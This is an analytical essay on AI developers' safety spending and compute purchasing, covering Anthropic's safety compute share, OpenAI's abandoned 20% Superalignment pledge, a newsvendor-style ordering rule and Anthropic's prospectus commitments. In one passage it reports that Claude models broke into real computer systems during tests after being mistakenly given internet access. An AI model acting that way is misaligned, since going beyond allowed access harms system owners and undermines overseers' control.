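In September 2026 Anthropic reported that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. For research that AI itself carried out, the share was 12%. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that the company called these figures conservative because it classified work that helped safety and capability equally as capability work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds the company's caveat that some safety research needs experts more than computing power.

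Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If the July week was typical, 6% of that is about $360 million. Anthropic gave no figure for safety research in its draft prospectus, and warned that the returns were unclear and that the work competed with model development for computing power, money and researchers, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

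In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it expects its figures to change if companies coordinate on pacing. This implies that competition helps keep the safety share where it is. The company also plans to let outside evaluators check such measurements.

Anthropic's list of safety goals gives a hint of how safety work divides between quick and slow projects, though no single percentage can show this. In May 2026 the company postponed the first phase of its "moonshot" research from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could speed up a nearer-term goal of broadly improving its safeguards. Anthropic expected this to improve safety more, and doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, "when powerful AI may be developed".

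Anthropic hedged by moving people for four and a half months while still planning to complete the phase. It did not go as far as dropping every project that needs more than two years, which would have been a bet that little time is left. Recent incidents are another reason to move people to urgent work. On 30 July the company disclosed three cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests, because an outside firm's test environment had mistakenly given them internet access. A month later it set out its response in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Problems like these need fixing within weeks, often by the same few experts.

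### Governments and foundations

Governments are better placed than companies to pay for slow work, because they can fund universities for decades and have no product deadlines. But much of their AI safety work is quick work on current models. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, is best known for testing them. In their 2027 scenario, Taylor and MacAskill assume that the American government will have made no major investment in safety research by the time AI takes over AI research.

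The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, pledged $1 billion in grants over the following year in March 2026, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). The grants are for health research and for AI's effects on jobs, the economy and mental health, so only part of the money, if any, will pay for work on controlling advanced AI. An earlier pledge of $25 billion for similar causes had no time frame. The foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth $130 billion in October 2025, so the yearly grants are less than 1% of it. Cook and Corlouer's lowest spending rate was about 5%, although they modelled a funder that cared only about AI risk. The foundation's rate of spending would suit the slow case much better than the fast one.

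### What became of OpenAI's 20%

OpenAI made the best-known pledge on safety spending. In July 2023 it set up a "Superalignment" team to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people, and promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests, although they came to far less than the promised 20%.

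The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023. If the company's computing power has since grown tenfold, the same amount would be 2% of today's total. OpenAI did not publish figures that would let outsiders check whether it was keeping the pledge.

That pledge is separate from the roughly 20% that monitoring now adds to OpenAI's computing needs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). Monitoring protects against present models and would not replace the long-term research the 2023 team was meant to do.

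Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a promise that would be harder to evade, in which companies would regularly disclose how they divide their computing power and independent auditors would check the figures. In their example, a company starts with 64% of its computing power on capability research and 4% on other research, including safety. A cap then moves computing power to customers and safety, which reduces capability research to 19% and raises other research to 11%. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the fastest phase of AI progress by about a year, which they think is too little by itself. The extra computing power would do less good than its size suggests unless the number of safety researchers also grew.

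Auditors would also need a definition of safety research that a company couldn't stretch. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes counting doubtful cases as capability research and ignoring work that needs little computing power. Anthropic, in its own count, also tended to class work that served both purposes as capability research. A strict definition may understate what a company does for safety, but it lets outsiders see whether safety's share is rising or falling.

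## How much computing capacity to pay for in advance

An AI developer has to order computing power long before it knows what customers will pay. Building or reserving a data centre takes one to two years, and many contracts oblige the buyer to pay even if the machines stand idle. A developer loses customers and perhaps its place at the frontier if it orders too little, but it can go bankrupt if it orders too much.

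*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) recounts an example Amodei gave in a February 2026 interview. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, to a pace of roughly $10 billion a year. Two more years of such growth would bring it to $1 trillion, so in theory the company could have ordered about $1 trillion a year of computing power for the end of 2027. But if it had done so and revenue then came to only $800 billion, Amodei said, "no hedge on Earth" could save the company.

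| How revenue grows from $10 billion | Yearly pace after two years | Gap against a $1 trillion bill |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | $1 trillion | None |
| Fivefold a year | $250 billion | $750 billion |
| Tenfold a year, but starting a year late | $100 billion | $900 billion |

A company that ordered for fivefold growth and got tenfold would have to turn away three quarters of its customers, but it would survive. Amodei therefore chose to risk having too little capacity. He thought some rivals, whom he didn't name, hadn't understood the risks they were taking. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks"* (2026) interprets this as a criticism of OpenAI. OpenAI had announced deals for more than 30 gigawatts of capacity in 2025, while Anthropic reportedly planned at least ten over several years.

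### Why a good forecast of AI progress isn't enough

Amodei thought that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist within one to two years, but he was much less sure when trillions in revenue would follow. He suggested one or two years later, or possibly five, though he doubted it would take that long. Adding the two delays puts the revenue two to seven years away. Even someone who knew exactly when the AI would arrive would face a four-year range for the revenue, which is longer than it takes to build a data centre.

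His example was medicine. An AI that could invent cures would still have to wait for laboratory work, factories and regulators, and the first COVID-19 vaccines took about a year and a half to reach most people after scientists developed them. Drug companies would also keep part of the money. Other industries face the same delay because businesses are slow to adopt AI.

Competition adds a third uncertainty, since the revenue may go to a competitor. Prices for processing text with AI fell by 97% between the end of 2024 and the autumn of 2026, according to Morningstar data in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter. Faster progress can therefore hurt a developer that has already paid for its capacity, because each model has less time to earn money before a better or cheaper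 one replaces it.

Revenue follows capability only loosely, as Anthropic's own figures for 2026 show. Its revenue grew by 145% in the second quarter and by 47% in the third. The first rate would multiply revenue 36-fold over a year, and the second less than fivefold. Yet METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before during those months. The slowdown probably had more to do with rivals, and perhaps the season, than with a lack of technical progress.

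### The rule for buying when demand is uncertain

Operations researchers call this kind of choice the newsvendor problem, after a seller who has to buy the morning's papers before knowing how many people will want one. Let Cu be the loss for each unit the buyer is short and Co the loss for each unit that stands idle. Let F be the chance that demand stays below the buyer's capacity. One more unit brings an expected gain of (1 − F) × Cu and an expected loss of F × Co. The buyer should keep adding capacity until the two are equal, which happens when

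F = Cu/(Cu + Co)

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $2.08 for each dollar it spent on computing power, by Tom's Hardware's calculation. If every dollar brought in that much, each dollar the company underspent would lose it $1.08 of profit, and each dollar spent on idle capacity would lose it $1. The rule then gives 1.08/2.08, or about 52%, so the company should order slightly more than its middle forecast.

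A dollar spent on unused capacity costs the company more than a dollar if the bills threaten its survival, because a company that can't pay also loses its future business. If each unused dollar costs $3 (Co = 3), the rule gives 1.08/4.08, or about 26%. The company should then accept a roughly three in four chance of having too little capacity.

The table converts these percentages into orders for a company whose middle forecast is $100 billion of capacity. The company sees about a two in three chance that it will need between $50 billion and $200 billion.

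| Revenue per dollar of computing | Loss per idle dollar | Buy until the chance of excess capacity reaches | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.08 (second quarter of 2026) | $1 | 52% | $103 billion |
| $2.08 | $3 | 26% | $65 billion |
| $1.72 (third quarter) | $1 | 42% | $87 billion |
| $1.72 | $3 | 19% | $55 billion |
| $6.84 (serving customers only, first half) | $1 | 85% | $208 billion |

The last row counts only the cost of running models for customers. Leaving out training understates the company's costs, because customers would leave if it stopped producing new models. The other rows count the whole cost of research against today's sales, although much of that research will earn money only later. The right figure lies in between, so a company's order depends as much on how it values research as on its forecast of demand.

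A buyer for whom idle machines are cheap should order more when uncertainty grows. If the company's range widened from half-to-double to a third-to-triple, the order in the last row would rise from $208 billion to about $318 billion, while the order in the second row would fall from $65 billion to $50 billion.

The rule simplifies bankruptcy by assigning the same cost to every dollar of idle capacity. In reality, a company with plenty of cash loses one dollar for each dollar of idle capacity until its cash runs out, and then it loses everything. Raising money from shareholders lets the company absorb more losses before that happens, which makes it reasonable to order more capacity.

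### From $518 billion to $900 billion

In late 2025, Anthropic was running out of computing power. Its coding tool had become so popular that the company had to restrict free use and raise some prices, according to Muppidi and Huang's *Future in motion*. Amodei said at the time that the "cone of uncertainty" about how much computing power the company would need was so wide that it was hard to avoid a mistake. Over the following months, Anthropic signed dozens of contracts with cloud companies, chipmakers, data-centre start-ups and former cryptocurrency miners.

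| When | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Draft prospectus, which Reuters reported on 29 September 2026 | At least $518 billion | Deals with six partners over about a decade |
| Public prospectus, 26 October | $782–807 billion | The sum that Tom's Hardware made of the deals Anthropic described, since the company left its own total blank |
| Amended prospectus, 2 November | $895.4 billion | Purchases and leases up to 2045, nearly all for computing |
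| Amended prospectus, 10 November | $900.9 billion | The same, with $451.6 billion falling before the end of 2030 |

International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) warns that these totals don't measure the same thing. Part of the rise comes from counting more contracts over more years, but some of it is new spending. Anthropic raised its possible spending with SpaceXAI (called xAI in the first reports) from $84.5 billion to $120.5 billion, and its minimum with Microsoft from $31.4 billion to $44.9 billion. The last total also leaves out contracts with no fixed price, which Anthropic estimated in early November could cost another $150–175 billion, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026).

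About 80% of the $518 billion is for commitments that Anthropic cannot cancel or must pay for whether or not it uses the capacity, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. If Anthropic spends less with Google than it promised, it owes Google the difference, and its agreement with Amazon has similar terms. The xAI contracts made up most of the other 20%, and about 15% of the deals that Tom's Hardware added up. In the October version, Anthropic or SpaceXAI could end them on 90 days' notice once the initial periods expire in January and March 2027.

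The commitments are very large compared with Anthropic's 2025 revenue, which was about $4.6 billion according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Sets $70 to $78 IPO Price Range*. They look more manageable compared with the quarterly results of 2026. The first-quarter figures and each quarter's computing costs are approximate because they come from subtracting one published total from another.

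| 2026 | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Computing as a share of revenue | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | About 70% | −$1.7 billion |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48% | +$1.0 billion |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 58% | −$0.6 billion |

(Anthropic's much larger net loss, $104 billion over the nine months, was mostly an accounting charge. The company had issued notes that convert into shares, and their value rose with its valuation.)

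The third-quarter loss came mainly from $5 billion of computing power that Anthropic bought on short contracts, at much higher prices than in its multi-year deals, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). Part of the loss therefore came from having ordered too little earlier. The purchases also show that a buyer who runs short can sometimes make up the gap at a higher price, in which case Cu is only the extra cost, not the whole lost sale.

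By early November, Anthropic had promised to pay $69.8 billion within 12 months of 30 September, and $447.5 billion in total by the end of 2030. The first sum is about a year's revenue at the third-quarter pace of about $68 billion. The remaining payments average $116 billion a year from October 2027. For them to take the same share of revenue as computing costs did in the third quarter, when Anthropic nearly broke even, revenue would have to be about $200 billion a year. That is about three times its recent pace, and close to the $190–200 billion it reportedly forecasts for 2028. Revenue would reach that level by early 2028 if it grew 20% a quarter, less than half the third quarter's rate.

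Even with no growth, Anthropic's money would last until about 2030. It held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Its share sale in November and a private sale of shares to technology companies should add about $105 billion, going by the figures in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* and in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Four and a quarter years of revenue at the third-quarter pace would bring the total to about $525 billion, against $447.5 billion of computing bills. Sales and marketing, at their recent 19% of revenue, would take another $55 billion, and the remaining $23 billion wouldn't cover staff and other expenses.

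So these orders are far less risky than the one in Amodei's example, in which a one-year delay would have been fatal to the company. But the calculation understates Anthropic's risk. It leaves out interest and the contracts without a fixed price, and the company will surely sign more contracts.

Revenue could also fall. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that businesses paying by use supplied about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year, and that many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver. It tells investors that it must increase revenue rapidly to meet its commitments, but that it expects growth to slow.

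### Why the cloud companies spend more freely

In February, Amazon planned to spend $200 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2026, Alphabet up to $185 billion and Meta up to $135 billion. By October, according to Fortune, those plans had risen to about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet and up to $145 billion for Meta, while Microsoft planned to spend about $170 billion. The four companies spent about $410 billion in total in 2025. The Next Web reported that, by Bloomberg's count, they and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending, including leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI.

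The leaders of Google and Meta have argued that spending too little on computing capacity is a greater risk than spending too much. Google's Sundar Pichai told investors so in July 2024, adding that the company could use any spare capacity elsewhere in its business. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that the risk of spending too little was higher.

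The rule for buying capacity explains much of their disagreement with Amodei. A company with a large advertising or cloud business can use idle machines for other work, and a bad year won't bankrupt it. If each dollar of unused capacity costs such a company 50 cents and each dollar of capacity it lacks costs it $3, it should keep building until there is an 86% chance that it will have too much. Anthropic and Google could therefore have the same forecast and both be right to order very different amounts.

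The calculation looks worse for the industry as a whole. When a cloud company runs short of capacity, some of the sales it loses go to its rivals. If every company orders enough to win customers from the others, together they will build more than their customers need, even though each has followed the rule. Alphabet and Meta have already spent enough to push their free cash flow, the money left after investment, below zero.

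The companies' fortunes are also linked, because Amazon and Google each hold stakes worth more than $100 billion in Anthropic, sell it computing power and resell its models. According to Yeni Şafak, the International Monetary Fund fears that if AI earns less than expected, share prices will fall, borrowers will find their debts harder to repay, and companies will not receive the revenue they had promised one another. The Bank of England had given a related warning in December 2025, when it reported industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with outside financing, mostly debt, paying for about half.

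Neither institution claims to know when AI will pay off. Both argue that the losses would all come at once, so a bank that lends to a developer, its cloud supplier and its chipmaker is less diversified than it appears.

### How buyers and investors can hedge

**Contracts that end early.** Under its agreements with SpaceXAI, Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives, which it expects in December 2026. Once it can end the agreements with 90 days' notice, it will be committed to roughly $9 billion at any time rather than the full $120.5 billion. But SpaceXAI can also give notice, and it competes with Anthropic, so Anthropic could lose the capacity when it needs it most.

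Flexible capacity usually costs more, and a buyer can use the rule to decide how much of it is worth having. If it costs a share π more than capacity on a long contract, the buyer should sign long contracts until the chance of having too much capacity reaches π/(1 + π), and rent the rest as needed. That point is 33% with a 50% premium and 50% with a 100% premium. The plan is weakest in a shortage, when every developer tries to rent at once.

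The data-centre company Nscale bills Anthropic only for capacity that it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted. Such terms protect the buyer if the capacity arrives late, but not if customer demand arrives later than expected, which is the case Amodei fears.

**Shared financing.** In October, four financial firms agreed to fund a new company that will spend $63 billion on Broadcom's chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers any shortfall between the equipment's sale price and 72.5% of the outstanding debt, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*. If $60 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $23.5 billion and the lenders would lose $16.5 billion.

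This spreads the risk but doesn't remove it. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, notes that such guarantees may protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the wider financial system. Some financing terms get worse for the borrower in a bad year. Anthropic may issue up to $42 billion of notes to Broadcom to cover lease payments, at a standard interest rate of 9%. If Anthropic's revenue doesn't meet the agreed conditions, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom may convert the notes into shares at a 15% discount.

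Fewer companies use Google's specialised TPUs than Nvidia's chips, so a lender would find TPUs harder to lease to someone else. TPUs make up the largest part of Anthropic's commitments. Its Nvidia capacity is the easiest to give up, except for the capacity under its Microsoft contract. Within the company, however, all the chips are fairly flexible, because Anthropic manages them as a single pool and can move them between training, research and serving customers.

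Anthropic has begun offering lower prices to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. These contracts are the most direct hedge because they fix revenue for as long as the company's bills are fixed. But the $10.8 billion that customers have committed is little more than 1% of what Anthropic owes its suppliers.

Investors also have to choose which part of the industry to own. Observer's *Dario Amodei's $518 Billion Bet Gives AI's Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) quotes the venture investor Veni Dhir as saying that suppliers capture "the most certain returns". Broadcom's guarantee makes that less true, because a supplier that insures its customer's debts loses money when the customer does. Lenders to Anthropic hold bonds one notch below investment grade. Shareholders lose money before these lenders do, but as thezvi points out, the lenders gain nothing extra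 if the company becomes vastly more valuable. Anthropic's shares therefore suit investors who think it will either fail or grow enormously, while its bonds suit those who expect modest success.

### Whether fixed bills make it harder to slow down

A developer that stops training new models still has to pay for its data centres. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that slower growth could strain its finances and raise the risk of default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. According to Yeni Şafak, it also warns that its safety measures might make its models improve more slowly than those of less careful rivals. Caution may therefore make it harder for Anthropic to pay for its data centres.

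For the next year or so, Anthropic's bills are not much of an obstacle to holding back new models. If it held them back for six months and lost half its revenue for a year as a result, or about $34 billion, its cash after the share sale would cover the loss seven times over. By 2028 the same choice would be much harder. The company would owe about $116 billion a year under contracts it has already signed, and losing half of $200 billion in revenue would use up its present cash in little more than two years. Each large contract Anthropic signs makes it more expensive to stop on its own.

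Fixed bills for computing capacity are a strong reason for a developer not to slow down alone, but a much weaker reason to oppose a joint slowdown. Training, research and internal use took at least 66% of Anthropic's computing power in the first half of 2026, and serving customers took at most 27%. Customers wanted more than the company could supply, and each dollar spent serving them brought in nearly $7. A company that trained less could therefore sell more and pay its bills more easily, until a rival released a better model and took its customers. A law that made every developer slow down would remove most of that danger.

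A joint slowdown would still cost developers money. Cheaper open-weight models trail the frontier by a few months, and if their makers didn't slow down too, those models would catch up and prices would fall. Investors who paid for rapid growth would also mark down the developers' shares, making it harder to raise money for later bills.

Disappointing revenue might also speed up capability research for a time, unless a rule limits how much computing power a company may use for it, as Larsen and Dean propose. If customers buy less than Anthropic expected, training is an obvious use for the idle machines, which the company must pay for anyway.

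Ordinary shareholders have little power to force Anthropic to hurry. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. But suppliers and lenders can still demand payment, whatever Anthropic's reason for slowing down. Three of the largest suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also build competing models.

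On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote. The share sale gave him the cash to keep that promise for now. But Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that new models could develop so quickly that it may not have time to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS that this was a question of governance rather than an ordinary technology risk.

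When developers order capacity, they could negotiate terms that let them slow down later. A contract might let the buyer postpone payments or resell its capacity if a law or a failed safety test required it to stop training a model. Suppliers would charge extra for such a clause, as they already do for short contracts. A government considering a compulsory waiting period could help by announcing it before developers sign their next contracts on the assumption that nothing will interrupt them.
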